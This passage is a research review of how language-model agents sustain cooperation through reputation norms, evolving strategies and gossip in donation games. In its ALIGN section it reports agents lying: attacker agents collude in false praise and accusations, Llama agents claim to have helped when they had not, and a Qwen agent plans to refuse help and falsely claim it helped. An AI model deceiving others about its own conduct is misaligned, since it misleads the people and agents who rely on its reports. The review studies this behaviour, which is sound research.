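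| Norm | A bad donor who refuses a bad recipient becomes | Share of time in use |
|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | Bad | 30.0% |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | 89.1% |
| L3, simple standing | Good | 0.5% |
| L4 | Good | 0.1% |
| L5 | Good | 0.5% |
| L6, stern judging | Good | 0.0% |
| L7, staying | Bad | 24.4% |
| L8, judging | Bad | 50.0% |

The four norms that almost vanish all approve of a bad player who refuses to help another bad player. Defectors, who never help, can therefore earn a good reputation by refusing one another. When Hilbe and colleagues put equal numbers of the three strategies together, followers of these norms regarded 31% to 50% of defectors as good. Once defectors are common, these norms cannot drive them out. Followers of L8 instead come to regard everyone as bad and stop helping altogether.

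Even consistent standing, the most successful norm, rarely produced a cooperation rate above 65%. It always recovers from a single disagreement, but so slowly that further errors build up in the meantime. Players who never help also take over if the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is too low, and players who always help take over if it is too high.

The donor's own earlier reputation is therefore more important to measure in agents than it seemed under public reputations. Pires and colleagues' four numbers per model do not include it. The longer test with eight kinds of recipient does show whether an agent approves when one bad player refuses to help another.

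### From private to public by gossip

Pires and colleagues move between the two extremes by letting players copy one another's opinions before they act. For two randomly chosen players, let g be the probability that both think well of a third player, p the probability that both think badly of it, and d the probability that the first thinks well of it and the second badly. The opposite disagreement has the same probability, so g + p + 2d = 1. After gossip of duration t, these become

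- g + d(1 − e^−t) for both thinking well of the player,
- p + d(1 − e^−t) for both thinking badly of it,
- d·e^−t for each kind of disagreement.

(The article misprints the starting values in the first two lines, omitting their q's.) At t = 0 reputations are private, and as t grows they become public. Gossip removes disagreement without changing the average opinion. If opinions of a player are independent and 90% of them are good, two people disagree about that player 18% of the time before gossip, 6.6% at t = 1 and 0.9% at t = 3.

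In the equation for stern judging, each round of judging doubles a small amount of disagreement and gossip multiplies it by e^−t, so the disagreement shrinks only if 2e^−t is below 1, which requires t above 0.69. With one wrong verdict in a hundred, the share of good opinions among discriminators is 50% without gossip, 80% at t = 0.5, 97% at t = 1 and 99% at t = 2.

Translating t into a number of messages requires care. Pires and colleagues define t as the number of times one player copies another's opinions, divided by the number of players. But a player who copies another usually still disagrees with others. If players choose at random whom to copy, each event removes on average a share 2/[Z(Z − 1)] of the disagreement among Z players. Reaching t = 1 with 100 players would then take about 5,000 events, or 50 per player. If all of them copied the same player, 99 events would produce complete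 agreement, which is in effect what a central record does.

*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* proposes a remedy that doesn't require gossip, in which players keep graded scores of one another instead of judging each other good or bad.

### Judging the recipient too

In all the norms so far, a meeting changes only the donor's reputation. In *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023), the recipient's reputation can change too. Yukari Jessica Tham and her colleagues did the same for players with private opinions, in a PNAS study reported by Kobe University (2026). They found a rule called recipient image scoring particularly effective. Under this rule, an observer comes to see a person who receives help as good and a person who doesn't as bad.

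With this rule, Jun would think well of Petra as soon as he saw Oskar help her. If he judged Oskar by his old opinion of Petra, he would think badly of Oskar, but he would have one mistaken opinion instead of two. The rule passes on the donor's opinion without anyone having to talk. The result does not contradict Murase and Hilbe's proof, because the proof requires independent opinions and here an observer's opinion of the recipient depends on the donor's.

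Tham's team used the supercomputer Fugaku to test more than a million combinations of norms. They found 61 that were evolutionarily stable with high cooperation, and all of them updated the recipient's reputation in some form. Under these norms, a person can lose a good reputation through bad luck in whom they meet. Tham warns that judging recipients this way could contribute to exclusion or bullying, and says it is an open question whether people really do so.

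Whether language models also change their assessment of the recipient is unknown, since Pires and colleagues asked them only about the donor. A researcher could test this by adding one question to each story, asking the model to assess the recipient after the interaction.

### Groups

Measuring a norm in pairs also isn't enough to predict how much cooperation it will sustain in groups. In the three-player game of Wei and colleagues, the common pool grows by a factor R before the players share it, so a smaller R means everyone gains less from cooperating. At R = 2, 656 combinations of a norm and a strategy sustained some stable cooperation, compared with 250 at R = 1.5, 128 at R = 1.1 and 24 at R = 1.02.

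Wei and colleagues sum up the 128 as "all good, help; one bad, halt". How a norm judges actions toward two bad partners hardly matters, because a population that stops helping when one partner is bad seldom meets two. The decisive case is one good and one bad partner, which a test with one recipient at a time cannot include. As the previous section described, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually disapproved of withholding help in that case, so this theory gives little reason to expect their norms to protect group cooperation when profits are small.

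Mistakenly judging a player bad lowers cooperation directly, and an attempted favour that fails has much the same effect. Mistakenly judging a player good keeps reputations high but makes free riders harder to spot.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

Players in the evolutionary model copy others, whereas many artificial agents learn from their own rewards. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) simulated 500 such learners under a fixed norm. Each was a Q-learner, a program that keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each situation, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries one at random. The agents played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with random partners. They could see their own and their partner's reputations, which a central system assigned according to the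 norm.

The learners ended up cooperating with good partners under stern judging and simple standing, but defecting under image scoring, shunning and a norm under which everybody is judged bad. In both successful cases, discriminating and defecting competed at first, and once enough agents discriminated, the rest quickly followed. This tipping point took fewer discriminators under stern judging.

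Image scoring therefore does worse here than in the evolutionary model, where its index is about one half. A likely reason is that it never rewards an agent for refusing a bad partner, which is a long-known weakness.

Whether the population reaches the tipping point also depends on how the agents learn. Chiva Gil compared four learning algorithms under stern judging at benefits of roughly two to eight times the cost. The algorithms that update their estimates with some randomness, or adjust for how rarely a situation occurs, coordinated better. He concludes that reputation systems work substantially better for such learners than Anastassacos and colleagues (2021) and Smit and Santos (2024) had reported. His results are preliminary and depend on a central system that assigns every reputation. He plans to replace it with agents that send each other messages, some possibly dishonest.

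### What the prediction assumes

Pires and colleagues assume that everyone consults the same language model and adopts its verdict, though they acknowledge that nobody has properly tested whether people follow such advice about cooperation. The assumption is more natural for agents that all run on one model. Agents that run on different models will disagree even when they have seen the same events. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually condemns someone who refuses to help a recipient with a bad reputation, while Llama 3.3 70B usually approves. This disagreement would recur with every new meeting, however much the agents gossiped.

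The private version has the opposite problem when all agents share a model. GPT-4o approved of refusing a bad recipient in 69% of stories, and the evolutionary model treats that share as a 69% chance that each observer approves. Agents who read identical accounts would mostly agree, so their opinions would be closer to a shared public reputation than they are in the calculation.

The model also has only three strategies. It leaves out players who help only when others can see it, although the experiments with people found such players. Hilbe and colleagues found that consistent standing may resist players who always or never help and still lose to a norm that differs from it in a single entry. An index calculated with three strategies can therefore be too high.

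*The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) models a mixed population with public reputations, in which artificial agents follow a fixed strategy and the players who represent people adapt. Agents that discriminate raise cooperation among the people. Agents that help everybody lower it, because people learn that they can refuse to help and still receive help. Agents that never help can eliminate it. If people hold a fixed bad opinion of artificial agents, much of the benefit from the discriminating ones disappears.

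A single index therefore doesn't show how much predicted cooperation depends on the setting. A researcher can calculate the index for both public and private reputations, include the strategies that the agents have used in donation games, and report the range. For Llama 3.3 70B, the choice between public and private reputations alone moves the prediction from the highest cooperation of any tested model to almost none.

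## Running a population of language-model agents over generations

In the evolutionary models of the previous section, players copy strategies from a short list. Vallinder and Hughes instead had language models write the strategies and passed the successful ones on to newcomers, to test whether agents that start with no shared rule come to reward generosity.

### One run, step by step

1. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, read the rules of the game. Each thinks briefly about what might succeed and writes its strategy in one sentence.
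2. Everyone starts with 10 units and plays 12 rounds. In each round, six donors give away any share of their units, and the recipients get twice as much. A donor sees its own strategy, the recipient's holdings and a chain of up to three earlier donations. The pairings rule out repeat meetings.
3. After a second game with the last-round roles swapped, the six agents with the most resources on average survive.
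4. Six newcomers replace the others. Each reads the survivors' strategies and scores, with an instruction to modify this advice into a strategy of its own.
5. The new group of 12 plays again, and the process continues for 10 generations.

Vallinder and Hughes ran this five times with each of three 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. A run cost $10.21 for Claude, $6.90 for GPT-4o and $0.09 for Gemini, so the main experiment cost $86 in total.

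Average resources rose over the generations with Claude, barely changed with Gemini and declined with GPT-4o. Resources declined in all five GPT-4o runs and rose and then crashed in several Gemini runs, while Claude failed to build cooperation in two of its five runs. Vallinder and Hughes write that Claude "reliably" generates cooperative communities, but three successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%.

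### Why final resources exaggerate generosity

The usual measure in this experiment is the average agent's resources after the last round, which can reach 30,720 units. To see where that number comes from, suppose every donor gives away the same share d. Let x be the average holdings of the agents about to donate and y those of the agents about to receive. After the round, the donors have (1 − d)x left and the recipients have y + 2dx. The roles then swap, so

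new x = y + 2dx and new y = (1 − d)x, starting from x = y = 10.

If d = 1, the first donors end with 0 and their recipients with 30. Those recipients then give away all 30, and the next recipients get 60. The amount doubles every round, so after 12 rounds half the agents hold 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 and the others nothing, an average of 30,720. Other shares give:

| Share every donor gives | Average final resources |
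|---|---|
| 10% | 19 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 45% | 259 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 55% | 604 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

If donors give 55% of their resources instead of 50%, the average agent ends up 53% richer. The vertical axes in Vallinder and Hughes's 2025 conference summary run to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. Agents would reach those totals if they all donated about 81%, 55% and 21%, respectively. The top of Claude's axis is 150 times as high as GPT-4o's, but reaching it takes a donation rate only about four times as high.

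Averaging resources over runs adds to the distortion, because the most successful runs dominate the average. If agents donated 80% in three runs and 45% in two, the average donation would be 66%, but the average resources would be the same as if agents had donated about 75% in every run.

The share that each donor gives is a better measure, as noted earlier. Researchers should average it within each generation of every run and report the first-round share separately, because donors then know nothing about their recipients. They also need a reputation gradient to distinguish a population that rewards generosity from one that gives to everybody, because the average share can be the same in both. For graded donations, the gradient can be the share given to recipients who last gave more than the median minus the share given to those who gave less.

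Vallinder and Hughes report that, in each model's best run, the average donated share changed by +4.35% per generation for Claude, +1.23% for Gemini and −1.65% for GPT-4o. These are probably relative changes, not percentage points, because nine rises of 4.35 points from about 50% would end near 90%. A population giving 90% would finish with about 13,000 units, twice the top of the axis on Claude's plot.

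### How much depends on the start

Agents in the first generation gave 44% and 47% on average in the two failed Claude runs, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society whose initial cooperation is below some threshold inevitably ends up in mutual defection.

Five runs are weak evidence for a threshold. If the starting level made no difference, there would still be a one-in-ten chance that the two failed runs were the two that started lowest. The higher of those two started only three points below the lowest successful run. Vallinder and Hughes plot ten more Claude runs with the same settings, which would allow a better test.

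The first-generation average also partly reflects how agents react to what they see from the second round on. A group whose strategies punish low donations harshly will have a lower average even if it started out just as generous. The average donation in round one would be a cleaner measure of initial generosity.

An experimenter can set the initial level of generosity by giving several runs the same first-generation strategies but different opening donations, say 30%, 45% and 60%. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) similarly varied the initial proportion of altruistic agents in a game where agents harvest a shared stock. When the stock regrew slowly, populations of most models collapsed early whatever their initial disposition, and DeepSeek-R1 lasted longest. When it regrew quickly, smaller models often survived longer if they started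 out selfish, because altruistic groups sometimes harvested too little and starved.

### What the strategies reward

Vallinder and Hughes compare the strategy of a randomly chosen Claude agent from the first generation with one from the tenth:

| | First generation | Tenth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Opening donation | 40% | 62% |
| Later donations | Average of the three donations in the chain | 76% of the recipient's last donation, 19% of the one before it in the chain and 5% of the third, plus 19 points |
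| Limits | 10% to 70% | 28% to 89% |
| Stingy recipients | No special rule | If the recipient gave less than 24%, a reduced donation of at least 25% |
| Extras | None | Small random changes and timed increases |

A strategy can sustain indirect reciprocity only if agents gain by being generous when others use it. Suppose every agent uses the first-generation strategy and gives 40% of its resources. Once the chain is full, an agent that raises its donation by three percentage points gets one point more from its next donor. Donors in each round hold about 1.27 times as much as donors in the round before, and the recipient gets double what the donor gives, so the agent loses by giving more, because each extra unit brings back only 2 × 1/3 × 1.27 = 0.85 units.

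Now suppose everyone uses the tenth-generation strategy. Within a few rounds they all give the maximum of 89%. An agent that gives nothing still receives a donation of 25% from its next donor, while one that gives 64% receives the full 89%. Donors' holdings grow by a factor of 1.84 per round. For each unit it holds, the agent that gives 64% therefore receives 2 × (0.89 − 0.25) × 1.84 = 2.36 units more than if it gave nothing, or 3.7 units for each of the 0.64 it gives. Giving more than 64% earns nothing extra, so the population could be invaded by slightly less generous agents.

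This is the best evidence that some form of indirect reciprocity developed, though it comes from one strategy per generation. Neither strategy excuses justified refusals.

GPT-4o's strategies developed differently. In the first generation, one agent planned to give 20% at first, then add 10 points if the recipient had given more than half and subtract 10 if it had given less. A tenth-generation agent started at 6%, added 7 points if anyone in the chain had given more than half, and subtracted 4 if anyone had given less than a quarter, keeping its donations between 6% and 42%. If every agent used the later strategy, they would always give 6%. Even an agent that gave away everything would receive at most 13% of its next donor's holdings.

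### Rival explanations for Claude's rise

Vallinder and Hughes consider three explanations. Claude's agents may start out more generous, they may be better at making free riders lose, or newcomers may tend to write more generous strategies than the survivors whose advice they read.

A generous start cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude was not much more generous at first than Gemini. The second explanation has some support. In the best Claude run, selection favored the more generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. If agents ignored reputation, giving would only make an agent poorer, and generous agents would rarely finish in the richer half. Their success in six generations suggests that Claude's agents rewarded them. But selection favored generous agents only slightly more often than not. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that this effect is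 weak, and it may not fully explain why donations in that run rose by nearly half.

The third explanation would account for what the first two do not. Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. With more generous newcomers, donations could rise even if the survivors were chosen at random. The 2025 summary explains Claude's success by the first two factors and does not mention newcomers.

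In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their instructions. When agents went bankrupt, the model created replacements by rewriting the instructions of successful agents. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The researchers also ran a neutral control, which the donor-game experiment lacked, where they removed two random agents each round and copied random survivors. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%.

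Rewriting alone may have produced about half of the improvement, although the neutral rise could be due to chance (p = 0.12 after correcting for multiple tests). The bias could be larger in the donor game because Vallinder and Hughes's newcomers knew the goal and saw the survivors' scores, so they could try to improve on the advice, whereas Pilgrim's agents never learned the payment rule.

Copying also needs a separate test, because newcomers may copy numbers and clauses whether or not they helped. Some clauses in the tenth-generation strategies could not have helped anyone. One Claude agent planned for the last 14% of the rounds, which it could not identify, and another planned to raise all its percentages until round 15 and then lower them, in a game that ended after round 12. Selection can't favor the part of a plan that never takes effect. If such clauses persist, it is because newcomers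 copy them along with useful ones, so longer and more elaborate strategies are not in themselves a sign of better norms.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would support the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers lean towards generosity | Choose the six survivors at random | Donations rise as much as before |
| The starting level decides the outcome | Start every model with the same strategies | Differences between models disappear |
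| Newcomers copy whatever they read | Add a clause with no effect to some first-generation strategies | The clause spreads as fast as generous clauses |
| Donors give more to everyone | Show each donor the chain of a randomly chosen agent instead of the recipient's | Donations rise as much as before |

For the random-survivor control, the researcher should drop the statement that the advice comes from the best performers. It should be dropped in both conditions, since it would be false in the control. Vallinder and Hughes also propose testing the newcomers by comparing their strategies while keeping the rest of the population fixed.

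The last control in the table, which gives donors the wrong agent's chain, tests the role of reputation most directly. Cooperation grew less with shorter chains, but perhaps only because donors learned less about the population. The wrong agent's chain still informs them about the population, but not about the recipient in particular. If donations still rose, the agents would be cooperating without indirect reciprocity. That alone might not make their behavior a norm, and *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) criticizes studies that treat converging behavior as sufficient evidence of one.

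### The hidden last round

Cooperation is not an equilibrium in a 12-round game if everyone knows when it ends, but Vallinder and Hughes's agents did not know. Zhu and colleagues proved a condition for cooperation in games of uncertain length. When donations are doubled, it requires only that another round be at least 50% likely. An agent in round 4 could reasonably believe another round was that likely, so its generosity need not be a mistake.

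Hiding the number of rounds stops agents from reasoning backwards from the end, but selection can still favor strategies that exploit a fixed length. Every generation lasts exactly 12 rounds, and the prompt tells donors which round it is. An agent that gives nothing from round 12 on ends up richer than an otherwise identical agent, and newcomers will read its advice. Once that strategy is common, agents gain by stopping at round 11, then at round 10, and so on. Ten generations may be too few for this to happen, but a longer experiment should draw a new random length for each generation.

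The survival rule also discourages giving, because survival depends only on an agent's rank and each unit it gives away adds two units to a competitor. For each unit given, the donor loses 1 + 2/11 = 1.18 units relative to the average of the other 11 agents.

### Paying to punish

In a variant, donors could also spend x units to take 2x units away from the recipient. Experiments with people have shown that such costly punishment can support cooperation. The agents' prompt included a warning that others might punish them too.

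| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect on average resources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Increased |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Decreased substantially |

Gemini's decline occurs because each punishment destroys three times the amount the donor spends, and what the players lose can no longer grow through later donations.

Claude's improvement is harder to attribute to punishment. If the runs were the same size as in the main experiment, agents punished each other in only about four of 7,200 encounters (0.06%), too few to have taught them much. The threat of punishment may have been enough, the warning may have made the agents more careful, or this set of runs may have been luckier. To separate the first two explanations, a researcher could keep the warning but remove the option to punish.

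*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* reports a public goods game with eleven models in which punishment may also have backfired. The median model's agents bought punishment in 97% of runs, and contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on it (rank correlation −0.84). Two Qwen3 models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change. The correlation doesn't show whether punishment lowered contributions, since agents may also punish more when contributions fall.

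### Newer models and mixed populations

In each of Vallinder and Hughes's runs, all the agents used the same 2024 model. The closest follow-ups with newer models also change the game, so they extend the experiment rather than replicate it.

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 2.5 Flash) in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies on request. Twelve agents with these attitudes then competed, and successful attitudes replaced others until only one was left.

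When the three attitudes started out equally common, the cooperative one won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. The neutral one, which cooperates nearly as much, won most often in the other two. The aggressive attitude took over in 2% to 27% of simulations. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, it took over in 12% to 65%, and when one move in ten also went wrong at random, in 52% to 77%. With eight aggressive agents at the start and no selection, it would have taken over in 67%. The starting mixture and mistakes therefore mattered in these newer models too.

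GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of Zúñiga Bolívar's models, while GPT-4o came last in the donor game. The difference between the games is a more likely explanation than model generation, which he suggests may be the cause. GPT-4o had also done well in the earlier version of his test, where its cooperative attitude won 53% of the balanced simulations with the standard prompt, the same as GPT-5.4 Mini's. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can retaliate against the same opponent for up to 1,000 rounds, whereas in the donor game it has to rely on strangers.

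Mixed populations without reputations did badly in large groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini and told it to be either selfish or collective-minded. Users tended to copy the choices of those who earned more. The agents saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not single anyone out.

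| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In Willis and colleagues' experiment with groups of 64, selfish instructions made up 81% to 91% of the population by the end. They conclude that such deployments need institutions to support cooperation, and name reputation as one candidate. The agents in their experiment had no reputations, so the results are a baseline for testing whether reputation helps.

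Tewolde and colleagues tested reputations in a mixed population of six models but could not simulate selection in that condition. They could simulate it for repeated play with the same partner, where replacing low earners with high earners raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 59% to 99%. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, selection lowered that share from 7% to 2%.

Under both kinds of reputation record, Qwen3-30B earned the highest average payoff and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning the lowest, so selection by payoff would probably begin by replacing this version of Gemini with Qwen3-30B. Cooperation might then fall, because the Gemini models were the least inclined to defect in the first round of the hardest games. Under repeated play, the same version of Gemini earned the most. The margins of error for Qwen3-30B and this version of Gemini overlap under the simpler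 record, though not under the fuller one, and the ranking could change as the mixture of models changes.

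## Letting agents gossip, and testing whether it holds up

In most of the experiments so far, donors saw an accurate record of the recipient's conduct because the researcher's program supplied it. Agents that work for different users may have no such record and will have to rely on what other agents tell them. Gossip lets a reputation reach agents who didn't see the conduct themselves, but it also lets the speaker lie.

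### Gossip among people

Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues (2007), in *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity*, tested whether comments could inform players of each other's reputations, using 14 groups of nine students. Players wrote kinder comments about people who had helped, and recipients with positive comments got more help than those with negative ones. Comments also swayed players who could see the recipient's decisions, so a false comment could outweigh accurate information. Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008), in *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness*, call this a strong manipulative potential, and then studied how people respond to several statements about the same person.

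In *Gossip Versus Punishment*, Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) let some online participants gossip during a first game. Those participants were also more trusting and trustworthy in a later trust game where nobody could gossip. Wu and colleagues regard this as initial evidence that gossip may sustain cooperation better than punishment does, and at a lower cost. Because the effect lasted after the gossip stopped, researchers who test agents with and without gossip should clear the agents' memory before each condition.

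These benefits depend on what people pass on. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* points out that gossip can explain cooperation only if it contains real information. The speaker's motive may matter too. One experimental paper is titled *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*.

### Why a report from the recipient can be enough

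Zhu and colleagues designed ALIGN to test whether self-interested language models can use gossip to cooperate. They prove that helping can be an equilibrium in an open-ended game if everyone sees every choice (public monitoring), but not if only the donor and the recipient do (private monitoring). Public gossip lies between the two because the donor's choice is seen only by the recipient, who then posts a message that everyone can read.

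If recipients report truthfully and donors refuse anyone ever reported for refusing, gossip supports cooperation under the same condition as public monitoring. A donor does at least as well by helping if γ ≥ c/b, where the discount factor γ is the value of a payoff one turn from now relative to the same payoff today. For example, suppose the donor loses c = 1 by helping and the recipient gains b = 5. Agents alternate between the two roles, so a donor who keeps helping receives −1, 5, −1, 5 and so on. Each pair of turns is worth 5γ − 1 at its start, which is positive if γ is above 1/5. A donor who refuses gets 0 in that turn and every later one.

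The proof omits one case. If a donor with a clean record refuses a known refuser, the recipient reports that refusal too, and the donor loses its clean record. At γ = 0.99, the donor would give up future payoffs worth almost 200 to save 1. It does better by helping, so refusers go unpunished. Image scoring has the same problem with justified refusals. Readers of the log can avoid it by ignoring refusals of agents who already had a bad record, since the log shows both the refusal and the earlier record. This works only while few agents have bad records, because a clean record is worth less when many potential donors refuse everybody.

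Universal refusal also remains an equilibrium when agents can gossip, for instance if donors ignore the log or recipients fill it with false reports. Even in the cooperative equilibrium, a recipient gains nothing by telling the truth rather than lying, because its message does not affect its own payoff.

### What an ALIGN agent reads and writes

Each agent has two modules, both prompts to the same model. The action module decides whether to help. It receives the agent's own memory, the public log of messages, and a notice that the recipient will publish a permanent message about the choice. When the agent is the recipient, the gossip module picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message of less than 150 words. The agent also writes short reflections on its choices and stores these reflections in memory.

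The instructions describe every agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. In the main experiments they also included advice on how to find an equilibrium.

Nine agents played 36 rounds, one for each possible pair, with b = 5 and c = 1. The highest image score in the results is 4, which confirms that each agent was a donor four times and a recipient four times. Zhu and colleagues told agents in the "infinite" game that rounds would continue indefinitely, but ended it after each agent had played eight. An agent that counted the others could have noticed when it had met them all.

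### Cooperation with and without gossip

The table shows cooperation rates in percent, averaged over five runs in which every agent used the same model. In the last column, agents knew the game would end after 36 rounds. Theory predicts that agents will refuse to cooperate without gossip, at γ = 0.1, or when they know when the game will end.

| Model | No gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.5 | Gossip, γ = 0.1 | Gossip, known end |
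|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat models** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 90 | 27 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 1 | 24 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 62 | 50 | 0 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 97 | 1 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 65 | 52 | 0 |
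| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 36 | 4 | 0 |

Gossip raised cooperation in all eight models, six of which had never helped without it. The increases for Kimi, Gemini and Qwen are uncertain because some of their societies cooperated and others mostly did not, giving standard errors of 16, 22 and 24 points. Qwen's standard error can't be quite right, since five runs that average 69% cannot have one above about 20 points. It may have been computed from fewer runs or with a different formula.

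With gossip and γ = 0.99, chat models cooperated 87% of the time and reasoning models 85%. The gap was much larger when helping was not in an agent's interest. At γ = 0.1, chat models still helped 50% of the time on average, compared with 14% for reasoning models. When the agents knew which round was the last, chat models averaged 38% and reasoning models less than 1%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are no less cooperative by nature but are more sensitive to incentives.

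That conclusion fits o4-mini and DeepSeek's Reasoner well but fits Kimi poorly, since Kimi helped in half of its decisions at γ = 0.1. The grouping is also doubtful, because "Instruct" in the names of Kimi and Qwen normally marks a model that answers without a long chain of thought. The two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 are a cleaner comparison, because they are the same model with and without thinking. They differed clearly only at γ = 0.1, where the chat version helped 27% of the time, with a standard error of 13 points.

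Gossip raised GPT-4o mini's rate of helping from 36% to 99%. With gossip, it helped almost always, whether or not helping could benefit it, so it was probably responding to the mention of an audience rather than to the value of a good reputation.

The advice in the prompt makes the last column harder to interpret. For a game with a known end, the advice was to reason backwards from the last round, which leads to refusal. Zhu and colleagues tested agents without the advice only in open-ended games. Removing it there hardly changed the average cooperation rate, but Gemini's rose from 60% to 91%, Llama's fell from 94% to 58% and Kimi's fell from 73% to 46%. It is therefore unclear how many of the refusals in the last column would have occurred without the advice. The paper's figures for a known end without gossip don't help, because they repeat those of a two-sided game in which both players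 can help, and the payoffs printed beside them fit only that game.

In that two-sided game, GPT-4o mini cooperated 91% of the time without gossip and 95% with it, so gossip made little difference. A model's rate of cooperation without gossip in one game can't be assumed to hold in another.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated a market with six sellers and six buyers, where gossip takes the form of public reviews. A seller earns more from a sale by supplying low quality, and a buyer gains from an expensive customized product only if the quality is high. With DeepSeek's Reasoner, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99% and the share of customized purchases from 8% to 95%. With GPT-4o mini, reviews barely changed the market.

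### A constant defector and two colluding liars

When every agent helps, we can't tell whether they would refuse a defector. Zhu and colleagues therefore added one agent that always refused to help and never posted messages. The others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. Most of their messages about it were negative, and the reasoning models criticized it more strongly than the chat models did. This result is the clearest sign that ALIGN agents use the content of gossip to choose whom to help.

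In a second test, two attackers always refused to help, falsely praised each other and falsely accused regular agents. With most models, the regular agents earned more than the attackers. But this comparison doesn't show how much the attack reduced help among the regular agents, since both groups could be worse off than before.

The severity of the attack depends on the pairings. Suppose two of the nine agents are attackers and every pair still meets once. Each attacker is a recipient four times, so together they post eight messages, one about a fellow attacker and seven about regular agents. Regular agents make 28 donations in total, so a quarter of the reports about them come from attackers, while only one attacker receives false praise.

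Zhu and colleagues write that agents check the gossip against their own experience. In the donation game they can do this only indirectly, by checking reports about themselves, because a donor has never met its recipient before. If Petra helped Mira and then finds a message from Mira accusing her of refusing, she knows not to trust what Mira writes about Oskar.

Once the attackers have a bad reputation, regular agents refuse them, so the attackers' accusations become true and detecting lies no longer helps. The regular agents keep their reputations only if readers excuse them for refusing agents known to refuse others.

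Agents made some false reports even without an attacker. In one example, a Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused. In another, a donor had helped, but a Qwen agent condemned him and advised everyone to withhold help from him.

### When donors report on themselves

In a third test, donors could publish their own account of their actions alongside the recipient's message. The table shows the cooperation rates in the open-ended game with γ = 0.99 and the share of donors' reports that were true, both in percent.

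| Model | Only recipients report | Donors report too | True reports by donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 92 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94 | 73 | 88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94 | 15 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 71 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 98 | 94 | 97 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73 | 22 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69 | 0 | 36 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still promotes cooperation for most models. But the average cooperation rate fell from 86% to 58%, and three of the eight models ended below 25%. Llama's figures suggest that its agents always claimed to have helped, whether or not they had. Qwen's agents never helped and admitted it about a third of the time.

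Recipients could still contradict a false claim in their own messages, so the chance to lie seems to have changed the donors' decisions about helping. In the first round, one Qwen agent explained that nobody had a record yet and that conflicting reports would leave readers unsure, so it should refuse to help and claim that it had. The plan earned nothing because the other Qwen agents refused too.

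### RepuNet: choosing partners as well as judging them

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) combines gossip with a choice of partners. In its system, RepuNet, 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini start with no links to one another. After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner's reputation with a score from −1 to 1, updates its view of its own reputation, and decides whether to keep a link to the partner for future meetings.

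An agent that feels strongly about an encounter can also gossip to a listener of its choice. The listener summarizes the message and rates its credibility on a five-point scale, considering the speaker's reputation and the amount of earlier gossip it found unbelievable. It then updates the target's reputation and may cut its link to the target. Feinberg et al. (2014) cite ethnographic evidence that people also readily gossip about and stigmatize group members who cooperate too little.

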